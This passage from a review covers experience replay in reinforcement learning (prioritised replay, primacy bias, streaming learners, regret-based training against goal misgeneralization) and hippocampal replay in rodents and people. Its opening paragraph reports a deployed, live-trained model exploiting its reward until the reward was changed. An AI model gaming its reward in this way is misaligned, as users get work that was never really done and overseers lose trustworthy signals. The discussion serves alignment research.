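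Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploits harder to get away with because real users want their work done and will object, so each exploit amounts to a bug report. That is true only if users' objections reach the reward, and in both of these cases they did not. In the case of the questions, staff caught the problem by watching the statistics. Jackson and colleagues present both problems as solved once the reward changed, so neither disposition seems to have become a lasting value. However, they don't report how quickly the model stopped or whether it still behaved this way in situations the new reward missed.

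RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop for code completion, in which a suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab and as rejected if they do something else or let ten seconds pass. Jackson and colleagues expect the delay before feedback to grow for agents like Composer, which may soon work for hours before a user looks at the result. With a new model version every five hours, some feedback would arrive after the model that produced the work had been replaced.

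## Replay buffers and shuffled experience in artificial agents

The learners in the last section used each experience once, or for a few passes over one batch, and then threw it away. An agent with a replay buffer keeps its experiences and learns from them again, usually out of order. Its most recent experience is then only a small part of what it learns from next, which weakens the feedback loop between behaviour and learning.

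### Store, draw, update, discard

Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, presented experience replay as one of three ways to speed up learning, alongside planning with a learned model and lessons from a teacher. In DQN it works as follows:

1. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It stores these four items together as one *transition*.
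2. After every few actions, it draws a small batch of transitions at random from the buffer.
3. For each transition in the batch, it computes a reward prediction error and adjusts its weights to reduce that error.
4. Once the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest one.

The error for transition $j$ is

$$\delta_j=r_j+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_j,a')-Q(s_j,a_j)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward in a stored transition never changes, but the agent computes the other two terms afresh each time, so the same transition can teach it different things. Replaying the step through the kitchen doorway has no effect while the agent still expects nothing at the counter. Once it has learned to expect a sweet there, the same old step produces a positive error.

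Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, started from a version of DQN that drew its 32 transitions after every four new ones, and so replayed each transition eight times on average. Uniform draws spend as much effort on transitions the agent already predicts well as on surprising ones. Schaul and colleagues therefore gave each transition a priority $p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon$, based on its most recent error, and drew it with probability

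$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=0$, this is the uniform draw. New transitions get the highest priority, so the agent learns from each of them at least once. Because frequent replay would exaggerate how common the surprising transitions are, the agent also scales down each update by a weight

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions. At $\beta=1$ the correction is complete.

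Suppose one transition in a buffer of 100 has an error of 1 and the rest have errors of 0.1. With $\alpha=0.6$, one of the settings Schaul and colleagues chose, the agent replays the high-error transition four times as often as any other. They raised $\beta$ from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. At 0.4, that transition still has 2.3 times the influence of any other. Prioritised replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

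### What shuffling separates

Mnih and colleagues explain the need for random draws with the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left. Nearly all its new experience then comes from the left-hand side of the screen. If its estimates change and moving right looks better, its new experience comes mostly from the right. An agent that learns only from its latest experience keeps adjusting to whichever side it is on, and it can get stuck in one area of the game, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. Random draws mix experience from both sides across many past games.

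Shuffling also protects against accidental cues that come in runs. Suppose an agent gets its first 50 sweets by reaching in a kitchen, and then its next 50 reaches there fail. If it trained on these experiences in order, with large update steps, it would develop a strong disposition to reach in kitchens before it met any evidence against doing so. Random draws from the complete record mix successes and failures from the start. This works only if the failures are already on record, so it can't help an agent that updates during the first 50 reaches.

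Shuffling does not separate a systematic proxy from the reward, because both are in the same transition. It changes the order of the transitions but not their contents. If every sweet the agent stored was red, every sweet it replays is also red, and eight replays just repeat the same coincidence.

Prioritised replay could help if the buffer contains a few exceptions. An agent that has learned to expect a reward from red things makes a large prediction error when it picks up a red brick and gets nothing, so it will replay the brick more often. Schaul and colleagues point out that uncorrected prioritising changes the solution the value estimates converge to, even when the behaviour and the mix of states stay fixed. Here the change would be welcome, and the correction would gradually remove it. But the method replays anything the agent predicts badly more often, including random rewards. It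 would also replay the brick less often once the agent had learned to expect nothing from bricks.

### When early experience sticks

Replay can also give early experience a lasting advantage. Suppose an agent never discards anything and draws one stored transition per step. By step one million, it will have drawn a transition from step 1,000 about seven times on average, but one from step 500,000 only 0.7 times. Early transitions have been in the buffer for longer, and each was more likely to be drawn at first because the buffer held few others.

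Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much training heavily on early experience can harm later learning. They taught a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a policy and value estimates from a replay buffer. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. Another paused after collecting its first 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. The second agent had still not recovered after almost a million more transitions.

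An agent that ran poorly because it made nine updates per step had still collected the experience it needed to run well, but could not learn from it. Nikishin and colleagues showed this by giving its buffer to a newly initialised copy of the same algorithm, which improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. In another task, balancing a pole with rare rewards, a failing agent made no progress even though it had reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts.

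Their remedy is to reset the last few layers of the network to random weights at regular intervals and keep the buffer. For SAC, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps. Performance collapses after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. The scores below are averages over the middle half of runs. On the Atari games, 0 matches random play and 1 matches human level. The maximum score on the robot tasks is 1,000.

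| Algorithm | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, joint data | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, camera images | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. Emptying the buffer at each reset was very harmful.

A reset should also be useful for studying dispositions, because it removes what the network has learned but keeps the experience it learned from. If a disposition comes back after a reset, it can still be learned from the stored mix of experience. If it doesn't, it probably depended on the order of learning. Nikishin and colleagues measured only reward, but the same procedure with a choice between a green lollipop and a red brick would test this directly.

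Networks can lose the ability to learn, a problem called *loss of plasticity*, even without heavy training on their first experiences. In a 2024 *Nature* study by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, a network learned thousands of tasks in succession, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a purely linear network achieves. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, remedies include restarting little-used units, adding new weights, changing the optimiser and normalising the activity within each layer.

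Loss of plasticity complicates the definition of a value as a goal that survives further learning, because an agent that can no longer learn much will keep whatever goals it has. Before treating a lasting goal as a value, a researcher would need to show that the agent can still learn other things under the same training.

### Learning without a buffer

Without a buffer, agents with deep networks have usually learned almost nothing, so replay does more than speed up learning. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) cut the buffers of DQN, PPO and SAC down to a single transition and tested them on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. The median score stayed close to that of random behaviour, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. Older algorithms designed for learning one step at a time also failed when combined with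 deep networks. Elsayed and colleagues call this failure the *stream barrier*. Performance recovered only with large buffers, not with small or moderate ones.

Their solution, Stream-X, has three parts. It rescales observations and rewards using running averages. It normalises activity within the network and starts with few connections, so that learning about one situation interferes less with others. And it limits how far each weight can move in one step:

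$$\Delta w=\frac{\alpha\,u_t}{c_t+\varepsilon},\qquad\text{where}\quad c_t=\max\big(|u_t|,\;\beta\,c_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $u_t$ is the proposed weight change, computed from the prediction error and the eligibility trace, and $c_t$ tracks the size of the largest recent proposed change, fading by a factor $\beta$ at each step. No weight can move by more than $\alpha$ in one step, however surprising the event. If an event produces a proposed change 100 times larger than usual, the next ordinary event moves the weight only about a hundredth as far as it otherwise would, and this reduction lasts until $c_t$ fades. The rule makes streaming stable partly by preventing the large single updates that let animals learn from one event.

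With these changes, streaming agents often did as well as agents with buffers. In one test, the floor under a simulated robot switched between rough and slippery every two million steps. The streaming agent recovered after every switch and did better on its fifth visit to each floor than on its first. SAC learned to walk on the first floor, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and never properly recovered. It kept failing even after transitions from the new floor had replaced the old ones in its buffer, so leftover experience can't be the whole explanation. Smaller buffers helped only in some periods. Elsayed and colleagues consider loss of plasticity a possible cause but say their results don't establish it. They also can't tell whether the streaming agent remembered how to walk on each floor or relearned it at every switch, so the experiment doesn't show that any of its dispositions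 lasted.

Sharifnassab and colleagues improved on an earlier version of Stream-X by choosing each step based on its effect on the network's output. Their agent averaged returns of 5,513 on the simulated robot Ant and 6,227 on Humanoid, compared with 4,898 and 4,920 for the earlier method. It also depended less on the other stabilisers. Without reward scaling, it still reached 5,423 on Ant, while the earlier method fell to 558.

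The policy half of this method may affect which dispositions form. Each update is sized to change the log-probability of the action just taken in fixed proportion to the advantage. In the simplest form of the rule, applied to the two-armed bandit of the last section, a rewarded pull moves the weights five times as far when the arm's probability is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Under Williams's rule, it moves them a fifth as far, and this slowdown kept the plain learner from committing to the worse arm. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a separate step size for each action can change the average direction of learning. They saw no harm in their experiments, and their agents use a baseline and a bonus for staying unpredictable, which both work against early commitment.

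*Squeezing More from the Stream* instead tries to get more out of each experience before discarding it. The agent learns to predict its own internal description of the next five moments as well as the reward. To make up for the lack of shuffling, the method removes the part of each of these extra updates that points the same way as recent ones. Over 26 Atari games, on a scale where 1 is human level, the score of one streaming algorithm rose from 0.03 to 0.62, and that of a version of Stream-X from 0.23 to 0.37. The agents keep the last five states, so they are not strictly streaming, but a five-transition replay buffer on its own raised another agent's score only from 0.12 to 0.13.

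*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* tested streaming on a simulated four-legged robot that had already learned to walk to a target by batch PPO. The researchers then changed something and let the robot continue learning for 1.5 million steps. The table gives the highest success rate each method reached, averaged over five runs:

| Change | Before adapting | Best streaming version | Better of two batch PPO versions |
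|---|---|---|---|
| One leg stuck | 6% | 97% | 49% |
| Target moved to one side | 0% | 85% | 9% |
| Slippery floor | 0% | 68% | 4% |

Streaming did less well with robot arms. In a task of pushing a cube to a new place, the best version reached 78 per cent, but all versions later fell to about 20 per cent.

All of these experiments measured reward or success, and none tested which goals had formed. For example, when the researchers moved the target to one side, the robot never reached it, even though its input included the target's coordinates. The robot might have learned to walk forwards, which had always brought it closer to the target, or it might have been trying to reach the moved target without knowing how to turn. The success rate of zero fits both explanations, and the later rate of 85 per cent doesn't show which disposition changed.

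### Choosing experiences by regret

The strongest evidence that the choice of experiences can change an agent's goal comes from maze experiments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner earned the same reward as going to the cheese. Only the remaining mazes, called *distinguishing levels*, could separate the two goals. In a second task, the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese. In a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce, so an agent could learn to collect keys for their own sake.

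The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with only those. They then tested each agent only on distinguishing levels. An agent that walked competently to the empty corner had learned the proxy goal, a different failure from getting lost.

Ordinary training draws new mazes at random from a fixed mix. The alternative selects mazes by *regret*, the amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible result in maze $\theta$:

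$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere, the best route earns close to 1 and the mouse earns about 0, so its regret is close to 1. Prioritised level replay estimates the regret for each new maze and keeps the mazes with the highest regret in a buffer for further practice. Suppose the agent samples 10,000 mazes, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of them, and the buffer holds 1,000. All 100 of those mazes could end up in the buffer and make up 10 per cent of it. Once the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret on these mazes disappears, so there is no longer a reason to keep them.

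A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the training mazes, which produces more mazes like those in the buffer. In the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

| Training method | How it estimated the best possible result | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | Not needed | The proxy goal, unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing (about 1% in the dish task) |
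| Level replay | Best result so far in that maze | In the corner task, the true goal with 1% distinguishing levels; least robust of the regret methods overall |
| ACCEL | Best result so far in that maze | In the corner task, the true goal with 1%; did worse than random mazes in the key task |
| ACCEL | Exact calculation | The true goal in all three tasks, even with 1 distinguishing level in 100,000 |

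Training on random mazes fails because it rewards average performance. With 1 per cent distinguishing levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the maximum average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training can stop within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and the proportion of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, it can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. Minimising worst-case regret rules this out, because a single maze with the cheese elsewhere is enough to give such an agent high regret. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average on any mix of the available mazes. In the dish task, training on random mazes for much longer made agents only slightly more robust.

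Regret differs from the surprise that drives prioritised experience replay. A mouse that has learned to expect nothing when the cheese is away from the corner is no longer surprised to get nothing, so its prediction error is close to zero, but its regret is still close to 1. Regret is much harder to estimate because it depends on what a better agent would have earned. In the key task, agents rarely opened many chests by luck in the distinguishing levels, so the best result so far was a poor estimate of what was achievable, and the regret estimates directed training towards the wrong levels.

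The method also works only if distinguishing levels exist and the reward in them is correct. If the training levels included none, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create them. Training on regret does not protect a designer who has never thought of putting the cheese somewhere else, or whose reward is wrong in those mazes.

Every method here used PPO and learned in batches, and the agents played the selected mazes again with their current policy instead of relearning from old transitions. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about online updates. It does support the view that the mix of experiences determines the goal, and it shows that a procedure for selecting experiences can change that mix a great deal. The random-maze agents learned to go to the corner even though their experience was shuffled, with each batch containing unrelated mazes in no particular order.

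### People can learn better in blocks

Engineers shuffle experience to reduce *catastrophic forgetting* in neural networks. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* explains that most networks store what they learn in weights shared by many experiences, so a large change in response to a few recent examples disrupts what they learned from older ones. The paper describes a small agent that avoids this by using separate parts of a fast memory for different situations. The agent learned about as efficiently one step at a time, without replay, as it did with small batches.

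People, unlike standard neural networks, can learn better by practising tasks in blocks than by shuffling them. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Timo Flesch and colleagues asked volunteers to decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The trees varied in how leafy and how branchy they were. Only leafiness mattered in one garden and only branchiness in the other, which the volunteers had to work out from the rewards. Some practised in one garden for 200 trials and then in the other for 200, while others switched at random. Those who had practised in blocks did better on a final test without feedback, even though the test switched between gardens at random, which should have favoured the other group. Standard networks trained in blocks forgot the first garden while learning the second, and did well only when the researchers mixed the two.

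The errors suggest that the order of practice changed what people learned. After blocked practice, they were more likely to keep two separate rules. After mixed practice, they leaned towards a single rule that combined leafiness and branchiness, and applied it in both gardens. If the two features are independent, this combined rule is right whenever they agree and about half the time when they conflict, so roughly three quarters of the time overall. It works much like a proxy, and people learned it from the same overall mix of trees from which others learned the correct rules. This is path dependence in rules for sorting trees, and the study did not test whether it also occurs in goals.

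Flesch and colleagues (2023) later reproduced the human pattern in a neural network with two additions. The first makes the units that signal the current task change slowly, so when tasks alternate quickly, the previous task's signal lingers and mixes with the current one. The second is an extra learning rule that strengthens the connections between each task signal and the units that matter for that task, which protects what the network learned about the first task while it learns the second. The model fits the data, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

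Mixed practice helps people in some tasks too, especially when no simple rule separates the categories. *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) found that the same kind of network can benefit from blocked or mixed examples, depending on how it learns. Language models that learned a rule-based task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights, did better when related examples came in blocks. Networks that learned by changing their weights did better when the examples were mixed. Blocks may help any learner that works out a rule from recent events, while shuffling helps one that stores many tasks in shared weights. People probably learn in both ways, so a schedule that suits one could interfere with the other.

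## Which experiences the hippocampus replays, and what replay does to preferences

The hippocampus brings back earlier experiences, much as a replay buffer does, but researchers have to work out its selection rule from recordings, whereas a buffer's designer chooses the rule. The rule matters because replaying an experience can have much the same effect as repeating it. If a learner moves its value estimate 3 per cent of the way towards a reward each time, one reward followed by 20 replays moves the estimate 47 per cent of the way. By replaying selectively, a brain could therefore turn small online changes into large ones for some experiences but not others.

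### Replay in resting rodents

When a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another, each at its own location. When the rat rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in the same order, but compressed into a fraction of a second. Most of this replay happens during *sharp-wave ripples*, bursts in which many hippocampal neurons fire together and the local electrical activity oscillates 140 to 200 times a second. According to Lee and Jung (2025), in *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective*, the bursts start in CA3, a part of the hippocampus where each neuron of a rat receives about 12,000 synapses from other CA3 neurons. When inhibition is low, as in deep sleep and quiet rest, a few active neurons can set off many others. CA3 passes the resulting sequence on to neighbouring CA1, which has few such internal connections.

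The hippocampus replays sequences both forward and in reverse. In 2007 Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki recorded 887 forward sequences in rats on a track, of which 841 occurred before a run, at the starting end. They also recorded 464 reverse sequences, of which 395 occurred after a run, at the other end. Other researchers found that rats produced more reverse replay after a larger reward and less after a smaller one, while the rate of forward replay hardly changed.

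The content of replay depends on what the animal is doing. *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch in the Content of Awake Hippocampal Replay* (Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry, 2017) found that replay in rats favoured the current path just before they set off and just after they arrived at a reward, but not during longer pauses. Task-focused replay also predicted more accurate decisions afterwards.

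Rats sometimes replay routes they have never taken, joining pieces of separate journeys. A rat that has walked from the nest to a junction, and on another day from the junction to food, might replay the whole trip before making it. A replay buffer like DQN's can return only transitions that happened. Rats also sometimes replay a recent route less than an older one.

*Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* tested whether replay contributes to learning by interrupting it. Rats practised two identical navigation tasks each day, with an hour of rest after each. Electrical stimulation broke up the ripples after only one of the tasks, and the rats learned the other task faster. This shows that activity during ripples helps rats learn where to go, but it doesn't show that this activity changes their preferences.

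Replay could affect wanting through the ventral striatum, where neurons respond to rewards and to cues that predict them. In *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information*, Lansink, Goltstein and colleagues (2009) recorded from the hippocampus and ventral striatum of sleeping rats. The hippocampus reactivated information about a place shortly before the striatum reactivated information about the reward there.

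Researchers usually have to measure human brain activity from outside the skull. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, is fast enough to follow a sequence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, can show that a memory has become active again but usually not the order in which its parts return. In *Reward biases spontaneous neural reactivation during sleep*, Sterpenich, van Schie and colleagues (2021) used brain imaging and found that people, too, reactivate rewarded experiences more than others during sleep.

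### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, and the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, slowly extracts what many experiences have in common. In their theory of *complementary learning systems*, replay mixes new events with old ones so that the neocortex can learn from the new events in small steps without overwriting what it already knows. This resembles the engineers' reason for shuffling. The theory describes consolidation as the gradual build-up of a lasting memory in the neocortex.

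Some people take this to mean that brains are not purely online learners. They think the brain stores the day's events temporarily and later trains on them, much as an artificial agent collects episodes before it updates. They point to the sedative flunitrazepam (Rohypnol), which prevents lasting memories, though people who take it can reportedly still recall a name they heard a couple of minutes earlier. If so, remembering the name for a few minutes may not require any lasting change in the brain.

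Defenders of the online view reply that the store itself consists of changed synapses. The hippocampus reliably changes after one event, while most of the neocortex needs several. As the hippocampus recalls the event, the neocortex may slowly learn it too, which would look like the memory moving from one to the other. The hippocampus could also keep its memory of a particular bear jumping on a particular day while the neocortex learns that bears sometimes jump. The defenders have less to say about the drug, which might stop a new change at a synapse from becoming permanent, though this is a guess.

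Lee and Jung review evidence consistent with the idea that detailed memories stay in the hippocampus. In some studies, hippocampal damage impaired old memories as much as recent ones, which should not happen if the old ones had moved elsewhere. Other evidence supports the standard theory that memories do move, so the question remains open.

The dispute is partly about words. If the hippocampus changes before the next experience, it has made an online update, whatever happens that night. Replay is not obviously a batch update, because nothing suggests the brain averages the day's events and then makes one change. But the objection is still important, because if lasting dispositions depend on the slower system, the choice of what to replay could affect them more than the change at the moment of reward.

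### Three accounts of what gets replayed

*Exploring replay* sets out an influential theory by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw, in which the brain should replay whichever memory would most improve its future choices. Replaying action $a_k$ in state $s_k$ updates the value estimate for that action, and the usefulness of doing so is the product of two terms:

$$\underbrace{\sum_a\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s_k)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s_k)\big]\,Q_{\text{new}}(s_k,a)}_{\text{gain}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^{\,i}\,P(S_{t+i}=s_k)}_{\text{need}}$$

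The *gain* is how much more reward the learner can expect on each visit to that state because its choice there has changed. The *need* is how often it expects to visit the state, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose a child at the back door estimates the value of going to the kitchen counter at 0.5 and of going into the garden at 0.6, and always picks the higher option. If replaying a memory raises the counter's estimate to 0.9, the child switches to the counter and gains 0.3 per visit. With a need of 4, the replay is worth 1.2. If the replay raises the counter's estimate only to 0.55, the child still picks the garden and the replay is worth nothing. Raising the garden's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 is also worth nothing, because the child was already going there. A child who sometimes picked the lower option would gain from that last replay by going to the garden more reliably.

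This explains why the direction of replay changes. After an unexpected reward, the most useful update is to the last step before it, then to the step before that, so the sequence runs backwards. In Mattar and Daw's simulations, where the learner sometimes picked worse options, a larger reward than usual produced more reverse replay, as it does in rats. Before a run, need is greatest for the places just ahead, which favours a forward sequence.

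Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, object that under Mattar and Daw's theory the brain would have to know what a replay would change before carrying it out. Mattar and Daw meant to describe the best possible choice of memories, not how the brain makes it, so this objection points out a gap in their theory more than it refutes it. The theory also predicts that replay will always serve the animal's current goal, but rats sometimes replay paths that don't. And it predicts that practice will reduce reverse replay more than forward replay, which some recordings contradict.

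Zhou and colleagues propose a simpler model that doesn't estimate value. During waking, the model links each item, such as a place on a track, to a context, which is a fading mixture of that item and the ones before it. During sleep, a randomly chosen item brings back its context, the context brings back another item linked to it, and so on. Neighbouring places have similar contexts, so the model tends to replay them in sequence. Reward affects replay only because the model stores rewarding and new items more quickly. With one set of parameters, the model reproduces many findings, including the replay of routes never taken, though Zhou and colleagues aimed to match the patterns rather than the exact numbers.

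In a process like this, the best-learned items come back most often, replay strengthens them further, and they then come back even more. An animal could therefore strengthen an early preference while asleep, without acting on it. The model avoids this by making an item less likely to start a sequence the more the animal has practised it. Zhou and colleagues assume that the brain has a similar mechanism and cite recordings in which inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus became more active with experience, but they do not model how the mechanism works.

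Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After learning the result, when no choice was coming up, they instead favoured replaying paths they had visited less in the recent past. This fits the idea of a brake, because it looks more like protecting old memories than strengthening current favourites.

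Lee and Jung propose that CA3 generates all sorts of sequences, real and imagined, and that CA1 selects among them by strengthening those that lead to high value. They cite an experiment in which switching off CA1, but not CA3, impaired the learning of values. CA1 cells with fields near a reward also took part in ripples more than other cells, while CA3 cells showed no such difference. The main prediction, that replay depends more on value in CA1 than in CA3, still needs a proper test. If CA1 simply strengthened whatever already had a high value, it would also need some way to limit that strengthening.

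### Surprise or reward?

Prioritised replay in machines uses another rule, which favours whatever the agent predicted badly. The four rules often agree, because an unexpected sweet in a place the child used to ignore is rewarding, surprising and useful to know about. They differ in other cases:

| What happened | Gain and need | Context | Simulation and selection | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
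| The usual sweet in the usual place | Little replay | Some, less with practice | Much | Little |
| A larger sweet in the usual place | Much, unless the learner already goes there every time | Much | Much | Much |
| No sweet in the usual place, and nowhere better to go | Little | Depends on how salient the absence is | Little | Much |

*Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) describes a task designed to separate reward from surprise. Six rats foraged for sugar on a maze with three arms, which gave sugar on 75, 50 and 25 per cent of visits. Rats got nothing for entering the same arm twice in a row. After 15 daily sessions, the researchers raised the best arm to 87.5 per cent and lowered the worst to 12.5 per cent, then swapped the odds of these two arms for the last two sessions. A rat that knows the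 original odds has a prediction error of 0.25 when it finds sugar in the best arm and 0.75 when it finds sugar in the worst.

The researchers fitted Q-learning to each rat's choices, with no replay at first. They then let the model relearn from up to 100 stored trials between sessions, using one of four rules:

| Rule for choosing what to replay | Did the model predict the rats' choices better? |
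|---|---|
| At random | Not overall |
| In proportion to the reward expected | Not overall |
| In proportion to recent prediction error | Slightly, but within the range of chance |
| Always the choice with the largest recent error | Yes, even with one replayed trial per night |

With 100 replayed trials, every rule helped in the first few sessions, but random and reward-based replay stopped helping after about the seventh session. Always replaying the largest error helped throughout, including after the swap. When the researchers shuffled the order of each rat's trials, none of the rules helped, so the advantage came from how the rats learned over time and not from their overall preferences.

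This evidence is indirect because nobody recorded replay in those six rats. Roscow and colleagues recorded from three other rats on nearly the same task and looked for pairs of neurons that fired together during the task and again during rest. Within the striatum, the most strongly reactivated pairs had been more active after a less expected reward, as the model suggests. Pairs linking the hippocampus with the striatum had been most active on the way to an arm that usually gave a reward. Their activity reflected predicted reward rather than prediction error, so the recordings only partly support the model.

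Reverse replay in rats on tracks also fits poorly with a simple error rule. A missing reward is as surprising as an extra one, yet it reduced reverse replay. The brain may use different rules right after a reward and during a long rest, which is when replay occurred in Roscow's model. Nobody has yet compared the two periods in the same animals.

If replay during long rest does favour errors, it should help an animal give up a preference that is no longer rewarded. Ignoring later rewards, a rat that has learned that an arm is rewarded 87.5 per cent of the time has an average error of 0.22 there, counting good and bad surprises alike. When the rate drops to 12.5 per cent, the average error jumps to 0.78, and unrewarded visits to that arm would be replayed first. But chance also produces errors. Once a rat knows the original odds, its largest average error comes from the 50 per cent arm, where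 it has nothing more to learn. Before it knows them, one lucky find in a rarely rewarded arm is a large surprise. Replaying that find would strengthen everything that was present, including any accidental cue.

### A gate in front of long-term memory

The fast memory could learn from a coincidence without the slow one ever storing it. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024), in *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, propose that an experience changes long-term memory only if short-term memory already recognises it. Their model works in four steps:

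1. An event produces a pattern $w^*$ of changes, strengthening some synapses and weakening others.
2. The short-term system compares the pattern with its current synapses $w$ by computing the overlap $r=w\cdot w^*$.
3. The short-term system learns from the event whatever the overlap.
4. The long-term system learns from it only if $r$ reaches a threshold $\theta$.

A one-time event usually overlaps with the short-term system only by chance. If an event recurs before the short-term system has forgotten it, the overlap is larger and the gate opens.

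Suppose recurring events make up 10 per cent of all events. A threshold two standard deviations above the chance level admits about 2 per cent of one-off events. If it also admits half of the recurring events, they make up 71 per cent of what reaches long-term memory. A threshold of three standard deviations that admits only a fifth of the recurring events raises this share to 94 per cent. A stricter threshold therefore keeps more one-off events out of long-term memory, but recurring events need more repetitions to get in.

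For learning from reward, the overlap becomes the reward multiplied by the learner's confidence in the action it chose. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar simulated a learner that met five meaningful stimuli on only 5 per cent of steps and saw random stimuli with random rewards on the rest. The gate still improved what the learner stored in the long term.

A batch learner averages out coincidences, but it needs many episodes before an accidental cue's gains and losses roughly cancel. The gate keeps most one-off events out of long-term memory, so there is less to cancel, and two or three repetitions can be enough. But the gate admits or excludes whole events. If the child's second lollipop comes in the garden, sweetness and redness may be familiar enough to open the gate, and the garden then enters long-term memory with them. The child still has to average out the garden over later lollipops eaten elsewhere.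 Neither method helps against a systematic proxy such as redness, which may even make the event easier to recognise.

The learner's own behaviour could also get an accidental cue through the gate. If the first lollipop leaves a short-term fondness for the kitchen, the child may spend the next day there. Any further treat in the kitchen then counts as a repetition, even though the child brought it about, because the gate responds to recurrence whatever its cause. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's analysis leaves out this loop because it fixes how often each event recurs.

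The gate lets through nearly the opposite experiences from those that error-based replay selects. A confident choice that pays off passes the gate easily but causes little prediction error, whereas an unexpected success from an unlikely choice causes a large error but fails to pass. The two could still work in sequence if surprise prompted the brain to replay an event until its predictions improved, and the gate opened once the choice had become familiar. No experiment has tested this combination.

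The best support for a gate comes from insects and birds. Fruit flies store a link between a smell and its outcome in long-term memory after repeated pairings but not after a single one, and recalling the short-term memory enables this storage. In songbirds, the rate at which a song moves to a more permanent pathway depends on how well the bird performs it. A gate that responds best to intermediate overlap would also explain why flies, rodents and people remember best when repetitions are moderately spaced.

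Repetition cannot be the only thing that gets an experience into lasting memory, though, since rats refuse a flavour after one illness. *Prioritizing Detailed Item Memories Through Post-Encoding Motivation Requires Consolidation* (Chamberlain, Shohamy and Baldassano, 2026) reports another exception, in people. Participants saw objects once each, in groups of four. For some, a signal after a group showed that remembering it would later earn money. Three minutes after the session, the signal had made no reliable difference to how well they recognised the objects. A day later, it had improved recognition, most of all for the objects shown closest to it. A later signal of reward evidently affected which one-off experiences lasted, although the participants may have rehearsed those objects deliberately, and better memory for an object isn't a preference for it.

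### Creating a preference during sleep

The most direct evidence that reactivation can change what an animal seeks comes from a mouse experiment in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells* (de Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues, 2015). While each mouse slept for an hour, a computer stimulated its medial forebrain bundle, a nerve tract whose stimulation is rewarding, whenever one chosen place cell fired. The mice received about 570 stimulations without waking. More than a third came during ripples, which took up less than 2 per cent of the sleep.

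After waking, all five mice spent more time in the cell's place field, four to five times as much on average, and reached it sooner. They had never received a reward there while awake. Two other mice would not work for the stimulation, so it was not rewarding to them, and they developed no preference. The cell didn't fire more as the session went on, so the mice had not learned to activate it.

The experiment shows that pairing the activity for a place with reward is enough to create a preference, even when the animal is somewhere else and asleep. Because the reward came from an electrode, the experiment leaves open whether natural sleep does the same. The experiment also took hundreds of pairings, so it isn't an example of learning from one event.

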